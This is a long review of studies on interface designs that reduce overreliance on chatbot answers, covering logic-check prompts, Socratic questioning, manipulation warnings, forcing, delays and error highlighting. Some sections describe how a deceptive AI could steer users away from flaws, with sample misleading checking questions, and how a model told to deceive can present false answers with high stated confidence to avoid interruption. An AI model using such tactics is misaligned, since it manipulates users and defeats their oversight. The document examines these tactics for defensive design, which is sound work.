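Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and tasks. It seems to show that the assumptions prompt made people less accurate:

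| Analysis | Assumptions compared with what-if | Assumptions compared with no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, unadjusted | Lower (p = 0.008) | No significant difference |
| Accuracy, unadjusted | Higher (p = 0.04) | No significant difference |
| Accuracy, adjusted model | Lower (33% against 58%) | Lower (33% against 52%; odds ratio 0.45) |

The odds of giving accurate feedback were about 0.49 to 1 with the assumptions prompt (33% accuracy) and about 1.08 to 1 in the other group (52% accuracy). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 0.45, which means the odds of being accurate were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt.

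The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome was reversed, so that its "accuracy" was really the rate of inaccurate feedback. The model ranks the four conditions in exactly the opposite order from the unadjusted results, and it gives higher accuracy for the tasks with planted errors, on which people actually did worse. Ghosh and colleagues also label the outcome as accuracy but take the assumptions prompt's low figure to mean that people made fewer wrong judgments about errors.

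If this is right, the adjusted accuracy figures should be 67% with the assumptions prompt, 48% with no prompt and 42% with the what-if prompt. The odds of accurate feedback would then be more than twice as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt, which would support the abstract. But this is an inference from the pattern of results. The paper describes the two analyses as consistent and doesn't mention the reversal.

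Reversing the outcome wouldn't settle whether the prompt works, because the model's results also conflict on whether it differs from no prompt. The p-value for that comparison is 0.002 in one test and 0.33 after correction for multiple comparisons, but correcting for comparisons among four groups should raise 0.002 to only about 0.01. Until somebody resolves this discrepancy, the experiment supports choosing the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt, but doesn't show that the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt.

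Interviews with another 12 people suggest why looking for assumptions might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The prompt led them to recheck a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source document. The what-if prompt asks people to imagine a change and trace its consequences, but participants often used it to double-check the existing plan instead.

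Checking a plan against a source document is also easier than checking a chatbot's claim about the world. Participants had the reviews, minutes or article in front of them, while someone reading explanation B would have to find the emissions figures. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. An assumptions prompt may need similar conditions to work.

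### Chatbots that ask instead of telling

A chatbot can also guide a whole conversation with questions, a method known as Socratic questioning. This might teach users to judge claims for themselves and so better prepare them for misleading explanations from other systems.

Conversations with an accurate chatbot don't necessarily teach this skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new ones without help. The researchers used GPT-4o with web search and instructed it to persuade people of the correct answer.

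Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one almost always kept it.

The benefit didn't carry over to new items. When participants judged items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline came from fake items, and participants recognised real news about as well as before.

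This is good evidence that the conversations corrected beliefs without building a lasting skill, but weaker evidence that they damaged a skill people already had. At the start of the last session, before using the chatbot, participants were only 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, and the difference was not significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot may explain part of the larger fall after the conversations. They also don't describe a comparison group that judged news over the same four weeks without a chatbot, so some of the decline may be unrelated to AI.

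The researchers then examined whether the style of conversation mattered. They used a language model to identify 21 kinds of conversational strategy, such as asking guided questions or giving away the answer at the start. They then compared how often these occurred with how well people detected fake items:

| Strategy | Correlation with accuracy before using the AI |
|---|---|
| Asking guided questions | 0.46 |
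| Asking people to reflect on their progress | 0.34 |
| Giving away the answer at the start | −0.31 |
| Comparing the item with known facts | −0.40 |

Guided questions had a weak negative correlation (−0.18) with accuracy during the conversations. In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry says AI systems that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. Danry describes this as a trade-off between speed and effort.

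This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a chatbot that asked questions or one that gave direct answers. The chatbot adapted to what people wrote, so those who were already good at spotting fake news may have led it to ask more questions. Some of the correlations could also be due to chance, because the study compared so many strategies. To test the idea, researchers would need to give similar people the same facts, as questions for some and as direct answers for others, and then measure how well they judge new claims on their own.

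Telling people things can also build skill. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 628 people in which a system predicted what a person was likely to choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. These explanations improved people's independent decisions more than ordinary explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and they didn't make decisions less accurate. Addressing the user's own reasoning may matter more than phrasing the information as a question.

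Checking the logic also has to affect what the user does next. The Socratic writing assistant in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) questions students about their arguments and then helps them turn their reflections into revisions. For a factual question, the equivalent would be to show users the AI's answer again after the logic check and ask whether they still accept it.

Danry has since become more interested in alternatives to this kind of reflection. Danry and Maes (2026) say in *Augmenting Intuition* that prompts to reflect are effective, but argue that they take effort, interrupt people's work and do not directly improve the intuitions behind most judgments.

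### Considering the opposite

Another way to check an answer is to ask why it might be wrong, which is often called "consider the opposite". None of the designs in the meal experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked this question, so its result is not evidence for this prompt. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless write that the experiment showed that such a question reduces overreliance.

The closest test of asking users to check the logic is the what-if prompt, in which people were asked to imagine that part of the AI's plan had failed. It didn't reduce overreliance. But it isn't quite the same as checking the logic, because people can think through the failure of one step without considering whether the whole plan is wrong.

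Asking people to consider the opposite might help more with a false headline, since those who know something about the subject could recall a fact that contradicts it. But the prompt would also make them look for objections to correct answers. Unless they find better objections to false answers than to true ones, they will only become more cautious. People who know little about the subject may not find any good objections.

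Users could ask the AI to argue the other side, but it can argue either side fluently, as the two explanations of a plane's black box showed.

### Warnings about manipulative tactics

Some interfaces do part of the checking for users by pointing out how a chatbot is trying to influence them. Smith and colleagues built DISARM to identify tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. It first shows a notice that users must see, then labels manipulative replies during the conversation. Users can open a label to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible hidden aim.

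An early version also had a side panel listing every tactic it detected. The 12 people who tried that version rarely used the panel, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. Smith and colleagues removed the panel and kept the labels next to the replies.

DISARM greatly reduced a manipulative chatbot's influence, but the experiment included no honest chatbot for comparison. Participants who saw the labels also rated the advice as less actionable and the chatbot as less reliable. These were sensible reactions to a chatbot with a harmful aim, but they would be a problem if the labels appeared on honest answers.

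In the AI Watchdog experiment, dismissible warnings made people less likely to follow manipulative suggestions, but the experiment didn't measure whether they still accepted good advice. The results suggest that noticing manipulation and resisting it are partly separate. Across all conditions, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Participants flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time, yet it had the highest compliance rate (77%). Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a shopping experiment in which people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

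Warnings about tactics have a similar weakness to validity checks. Explanation B is a calm, valid argument with a false premise. It contains no flattery, emotional appeal or false authority, so a system that looks only for manipulation might miss it. A correct answer can also come with flattery. These warnings can help users notice how a chatbot is trying to persuade them, but they don't test whether its answer is true.

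### Who writes the questions

The main objection to logic checks is that a deceptive AI could write questions that steer users away from the flaw. Suppose the AI has defended the vaccine headline with explanation A, and the product asks it to help the user check its reasoning. It could ask:

- Do vaccine makers use lyophilisation and chromatography?
- Do greenhouse gases warm the planet?

The user can look up both facts and find them true. But neither question is about the claim the headline depends on, that vaccine production releases more gas than other activities. After checking, the user has more reason to trust a false answer.

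An AI can cause the same problem without being designed to mislead. If it fails to detect an error in its answer, its questions won't necessarily address the mistaken part. The helpful questions in the 2023 study by Danry and colleagues came from a system that was always correct, so the study can't show what happens when the system asking the questions is wrong.

One solution is to use the same questions every time and have the interface display them outside the chat, where the AI can't change them. For example:

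1. If everything in this explanation were true, could the answer still be false?
2. Which statement does the answer depend on most?
3. What source, other than this AI, shows that the statement is true?

The first question exposes the gap in explanation A. The second and third would lead a reader of explanation B to the claim about emissions and then to outside evidence. The AI should not supply that evidence or suggest answers to the questions, because doing so would give it another chance to influence the user's check.

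Fixed questions are harder to manipulate, but they don't tell users where the flaw is, and people may stop reading them after seeing them many times. A deceptive AI can also prepare for them by making its arguments valid and inventing sources, so the third question helps only if users open the source and check whether it supports the statement.

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the assumptions questions for each plan, while the what-if questions followed a template. The assumptions questions led to less overreliance, but people also had to do different things for the two prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether fixed questions work better than tailored ones. The researchers had told GPT-4o to plant the errors, but they didn't ask it to hide them when it wrote the questions.

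A separate checker could ask more specific questions without relying on the AI that gave the answer. AI Watchdog uses its own model to examine each of the chatbot's messages, so the chatbot doesn't control when warnings appear. A similar system could compare an explanation with its conclusion and ask the user about the largest gap between them. For explanation A, it might ask how emissions from vaccine production compare with those from electricity generation.

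A separate checker can still be wrong. Two language models may make the same factual error, particularly if they were trained on similar text, and a checker without outside sources can't reliably detect a false premise. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which continuous monitoring helped people tell true information from false, but mistaken monitors led them away from accurate content. A checker should therefore show users the evidence behind its question, such as a table of emissions by industry, so that they can check its work too.

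## What the interventions cost and when to interrupt the user

A checker that finds a flaw in one explanation can prompt the user about that flaw without interrupting them on other answers. But most interventions take the user's time on correct answers as well as wrong ones. Designers therefore need to know how much an intervention burdens the user and which answers justify an interruption.

### Correct advice that users no longer follow

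In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing raised people's accuracy in finding the main source of carbohydrates by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an AI system must be wrong before forcing improves accuracy overall. The 5-point loss comes from the published averages for all questions and for the 3 in every 12 where the AI was wrong:

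accuracy when the AI was right = (accuracy on all questions − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI was wrong) ÷ 0.75

This gives:

- **Plain explanations:** (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72
- **Forcing designs:** (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

If p is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, the gains and losses balance when

19p = 5(1 − p)

which gives p = 5 ÷ 24, or about 21%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, people do better without forcing.

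The threshold is higher for the whole decision, in which people also had to pick the right replacement. Forcing raised accuracy by 6 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 4.7 points when the AI was right (from 45.7% to 41%). It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 44% of the time (4.7 ÷ 10.7), and few designers would release a system that was wrong that often.

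These thresholds are very uncertain. The published averages are rounded to whole percentages, which alone could put the first threshold anywhere from 16% to 25% and the second anywhere from 34% to 53%. Chance adds even more uncertainty, because the averages for all questions have standard errors of about 2 points. The loss on correct advice in finding the carbohydrate source could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 12 points, which would put the first threshold anywhere from zero to about 40%. The calculation also assumes that people would react the same way to an AI with a different error rate.

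So far, every mistake has counted equally. But suppose an AI tells people whether two medicines are safe together. Following a wrong "yes" could put someone in hospital, while doubting a correct "yes" may only cost a call to a pharmacist. If the first mistake is k times as costly as the second, the threshold for the carbohydrate measure becomes 5 ÷ (5 + 19k), and the threshold for the whole decision changes in the same way:

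| Cost of following wrong advice, relative to missing correct advice | Threshold: carbohydrate source | Threshold: whole decision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 21% | 44% |
| Twice as high | 12% | 28% |
| 5 times as high | 5% | 13% |
| 10 times as high | 3% | 7% |

The thresholds rise when ignoring correct advice does more harm, as it might when an AI tells someone to call an ambulance. If ignoring correct advice is twice as harmful as following wrong advice, the thresholds are about 34% and 61%.

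### Time and effort

At the meal experiment's error rate, cognitive forcing led people to find about one more carbohydrate source in every 100 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If every question included the 30-second wait used in one of the designs, people would wait 50 minutes over those 100 questions to find that one extra source.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how answering before seeing the AI's suggestion affects speed and accuracy when people are in a hurry. In their second experiment, 316 people prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules on the screen. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the suggestion and a short explanation immediately, while others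 gave their own answer first. About half worked against a 20-minute countdown and a 60-second timer for each puzzle.

The score in the table is 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for an acceptable one. Overreliance is how often people followed a wrong or inferior suggestion.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, AI shown at once | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
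| Timers, AI shown at once | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

With timers, answering before seeing the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance by 15 points and took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, but did not significantly improve scores. Without timers, the two procedures did not differ significantly on any of these measures. At the speeds recorded with timers, someone shown the suggestion at once would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 in total. Someone who answered first would finish about 22 puzzles and score about 17. For a worker with a queue of cases, that is a large loss of output in exchange for less overreliance.

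In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Answering before seeing the AI's advice took about 17 seconds longer in both kinds of block. People who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, so in a workplace with frequent deadlines, answering first might take noticeably longer even in quiet periods.

There is less evidence on mental effort and satisfaction. People in the meal experiment found forcing more complex but no more difficult. The employees who had to write their own replies first may have made up for the effort by relying on the AI in other tasks. Physicians who answered first enjoyed their tool, but veterinary radiologists who did so seemed to find theirs less useful.

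### People who stop asking

Users of a real product can also leave. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied how waiting affects continued use. They analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and compare the answers. Some answers took unusually long because the companies running the models were busy that day, which let the researchers estimate the effect of waiting separately from that of a long or difficult answer.

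Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The chance of a second question hardly varied among the fastest eight tenths, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

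The median visitor waited 26 seconds for both answers, so a deliberate 30-second delay would roughly double the wait. Based on these figures, it would reduce follow-up questions by about one in 20. A delay with a stated purpose might annoy people either less or more than a slow server does.

Slower replies also made people less likely to continue the conversation in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The median reply took only 6 seconds, and most of the drop appeared as soon as replies were slower than the fastest tenth. Short delays may therefore matter more where users expect a quick answer.

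Users may stop asking questions once they have what they need. But they also use follow-up questions to challenge an answer, so a delay meant to encourage scrutiny could lead some people to ask fewer of the questions that might expose a misleading explanation.

The study eases the worry that a delay makes an answer look more thoughtful. When visitors voted for the better answer, slower answers did not win more often, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait.

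How the text appeared mattered much more. A stored answer got 57% of the votes that picked a winner when it appeared gradually, but 29% when the same text appeared all at once. Voters also called it superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. Chen and colleagues didn't test a long wait followed by a block of text. But a designer who holds back a finished answer should consider displaying it gradually, since showing it all at once might lower people's opinion of good and bad answers alike.

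### Prompts that people stop noticing

Habituation means that people respond less to something after encountering it repeatedly. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) measured it for computer security warnings in *From Warning to Wallpaper*. They scanned the brains of 25 people in one experiment and, in another, tracked the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers as a sign of attention. In both experiments, warnings that kept changing their appearance held attention better than ordinary ones.

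Habituation can start almost immediately. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual processing areas after people had seen a warning only twice (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined overall. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people chose and evaluated three phone apps a day for 15 days, according to BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications*. Each app came with a warning about the permissions it requested. People heeded these warnings much less by the end, but the decline was far slower when the warnings changed appearance by adding a symbol, turning red, shaking or growing.

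Changing only a prompt's wording may not be enough to stop users from dismissing it. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw the same message box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. Even if a logic check asked a new, relevant question about each answer, users might dismiss it because the box looked the same as before.

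Unimportant prompts may also weaken important ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that habituation to frequent, non-essential notifications can carry over to security warnings. If the same is true of chatbots, a reminder beside every recipe and film recommendation could make people less likely to read one beside an answer about a drug dose.

These studies tested warnings, which are easier to overlook than a step that requires a response. But users can learn to get past such a step by typing a few meaningless words. Most experiments on forcing with AI lasted a single session, so they would not have detected this.

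### Choosing which answers to interrupt

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues suggested using forcing only in the small share of cases where it was likely to improve the decision substantially. The choice of cases matters. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and forcing produces a gain of 19 points on wrong answers and a loss of 5 on correct ones, as in the carbohydrate measure.

| When the product interrupts | Answers interrupted | Wrong answers among them | Change in correct decisions |
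|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1,000 | 50 | −38 |
| One time in ten, at random | 100 | 5 | −3.8 |
| Only for high-stakes topics | 100 | 5 | −3.8 |
| When the AI is unsure (honest errors) | 100 | 30 | +2.2 |
| When the AI is unsure (all wrong answers are confident deceptions) | 100 | 0 | −5.0 |

Interrupting users at random reduces habituation and lost time, but it reduces the benefits and the harms in the same proportion. If cognitive forcing lowers users' accuracy when the product applies it to every question, applying it to a random subset will still lower their accuracy, but on fewer questions.

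Interrupting only for high-stakes topics gives the same count in this example, but it prevents more serious mistakes. It is worthwhile here if following wrong advice on those topics does more than five times as much harm as missing correct advice. Accenture, a consulting company, uses a similar rule for whole projects. Its employees answer four questions about risk before starting an AI project, and riskier projects get extra oversight, according to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. The article gives no figures on whether this prevents errors.

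Interrupting the user when the AI's confidence is low helps if low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong. In the example, 30% of the answers that trigger an interruption are wrong, which is above the 21% threshold. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because questions that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people.

Interrupting only some answers might also affect how much people rely on the rest. Swaroop and colleagues gave some participants a random mixture of no AI, immediate suggestions and the answer-first procedure. Without timers, these participants overrelied on immediate suggestions more than people who received them on every puzzle. The researchers attribute this to scarcity, since people may rely more on help they see less often. The difference disappeared under time pressure. Users who know that a product interrupts doubtful answers have a further reason to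 trust the others.

### Highlighting possible errors

An interface can avoid interrupting the user by marking the parts of an answer that need checking. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a field experiment on this by researchers from MIT and Accenture. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports 140 participants. They were research professionals at Accenture, who had 70 hours to write two company summaries using text from ChatGPT and any other sources they liked.

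The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw plain text. The second saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of information that ChatGPT had left out. The third saw the same orange errors and blue list, plus purple highlighting on terms that matched the prompt or other sources and were therefore probably correct.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | All three kinds |
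|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than people in the other groups, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. Highlighting didn't significantly change people's trust in language models or their willingness to use them.

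Marking the probably correct parts seems to have added a lot of time for no clear benefit. The group that saw only errors and omissions may have taken longer too, since a non-significant difference in groups of this size doesn't rule out a moderate increase.

Software and people together prepared the highlighting, so the experiment shows what a good detector could achieve, but not that software could find the errors unaided. The researchers also planted some errors without highlighting them, but the article doesn't give separate results for these, so we can't tell whether people paid less attention to unmarked text. In a survey afterwards, people who had seen highlighting were no more likely than the others to say they knew what errors to look for, so they might do no better than the others once the highlighting was gone.

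### Learning when to show the AI's answer

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had software learn which kind of help led to the most correct answers in each situation, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the person's Need for Cognition. The software learned from data on 142 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. For each question, the system picked one of four options more or less at random: no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a recommendation on request.

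The resulting rule mostly showed the recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and no AI help when it was wrong.

In an experiment with 316 new participants, people made more accurate choices with this rule than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. People high in Need for Cognition got 75% of the questions right with the rule, compared with 71.4% for the AI and 59% for people working alone. They also trusted this system more than the one that always gave its answer, so selective help doesn't have to make a product less appealing.

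A second experiment with 964 people confirmed the gain in accuracy. The learned rule did better than always giving a recommendation, always giving only an explanation, or choosing the kind of help at random.

The rule hid wrong answers instead of making people think harder about them. This works only if the system has a good signal of when the AI is wrong. The designers built theirs with data from questions whose answers they knew, but such a signal is much harder to get for open-ended chatbot questions.

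Hiding part of the AI's reasoning is not a reliable way to make people more careful. In the first experiment, people overrelied on the AI more when they saw the explanation without the recommendation than with the other kinds of help, including the full recommendation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further.

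Another approach is to adapt the interruptions to the user. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half as well. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were 70% accurate when they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and 55% accurate when they saw it at once. The other participants were about equally accurate either way and usually faster when they saw it at once. This suggests slowing down only the people who overrely, and only on hard questions. Identifying these people, however, requires some questions on which the AI is known to be wrong.

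### When the AI deceives confidently

An AI's confidence is an attractive trigger for interrupting the user because it is often available and requires no effort from them. Some systems state it as a percentage. Software can also estimate it from the probabilities a language model assigned to its words, as in the red and pink highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested. If a model tends to be less confident when it makes something up, either measure can catch some unintended errors, but it will miss those the model makes with high confidence.

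Neither measure works when somebody has told the model to deceive. Any percentage it states is part of the text it was told to make convincing, so a false statement can come with a stated confidence of 99%. The word probabilities also depend on the instruction, so a model told to argue that a headline is true will give a high probability to the opening "This is TRUE", whatever the facts are. The Abort-a-Palooza explanation could therefore reach the user without an interruption, while an honest answer that admitted doubt would trigger one.

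When an AI system might be deceptive, something outside that system has to decide when to interrupt the user. The product can interrupt on a fixed list of high-stakes topics, as long as the AI doesn't decide which topics count. It can also interrupt at random, which the AI can't predict, but most false answers would then reach the user without an interruption.

Interruptions could also depend on how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason added a pause when trust was high. This approach doesn't rely on what the AI claims about itself, so a deceptive system that had won someone's trust would still trigger the pause. But asking for a trust rating after every answer also interrupts the user. Participants were also told whether each answer was right, and without that feedback their ratings would be less useful for deciding when to pause.

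A separate checker can look for signs of deception in the conversation. Smith and colleagues gave DISARM a single compulsory notice and optional labels so that people would learn about the risk without repeated interruptions. They caution that poorly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of AI in general, so false alarms can also do harm.

### A guide to choosing

The first step is to find out why users accept wrong answers. A designer can watch some of them use the product and ask what they were thinking when they accepted an answer. The next step is to estimate how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. By the calculation above, it is better to leave most answers alone if errors are rare and mostly harmless. If a few topics are dangerous, a stronger intervention is worth using on those topics only.

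| Intervention | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | The user isn't thinking about truth | Improves decisions about sharing news; no direct test against deceptive AI explanations | Little time, but users may stop noticing it |
| Answer-first procedure | The AI's answer pulls the user's judgment towards it | Reduces overreliance on ordinary errors in some studies; deceptive explanations still persuade people who answer first | Some correct advice lost; 14 extra seconds per puzzle under time pressure |
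| Delayed reveal | The user accepts in haste | Mixed results, all with ordinary errors | Waiting, and perhaps one follow-up question in 20 for a 30-second delay |
| Answer on request | The user sees advice they don't need | Little separate evidence; some people ask for the answer almost every time | People who don't ask miss correct advice |
| Partial explanation | The user doesn't work through the reasons | Conflicting results | Can remove the clue that reveals an error |
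| Logic check | The user doesn't test the argument | Specific questions from an accurate AI help; general prompts remain unproven | Effort on every answer, with little protection against false premises |
| Highlighting errors and omissions | The user doesn't know where to look | Helped professionals find both in one field experiment | Somebody has to find the errors first |
| Links to independent sources | The user lacks the knowledge to judge | People accept fewer wrong answers, but many never open the links | Time to read and compare sources |
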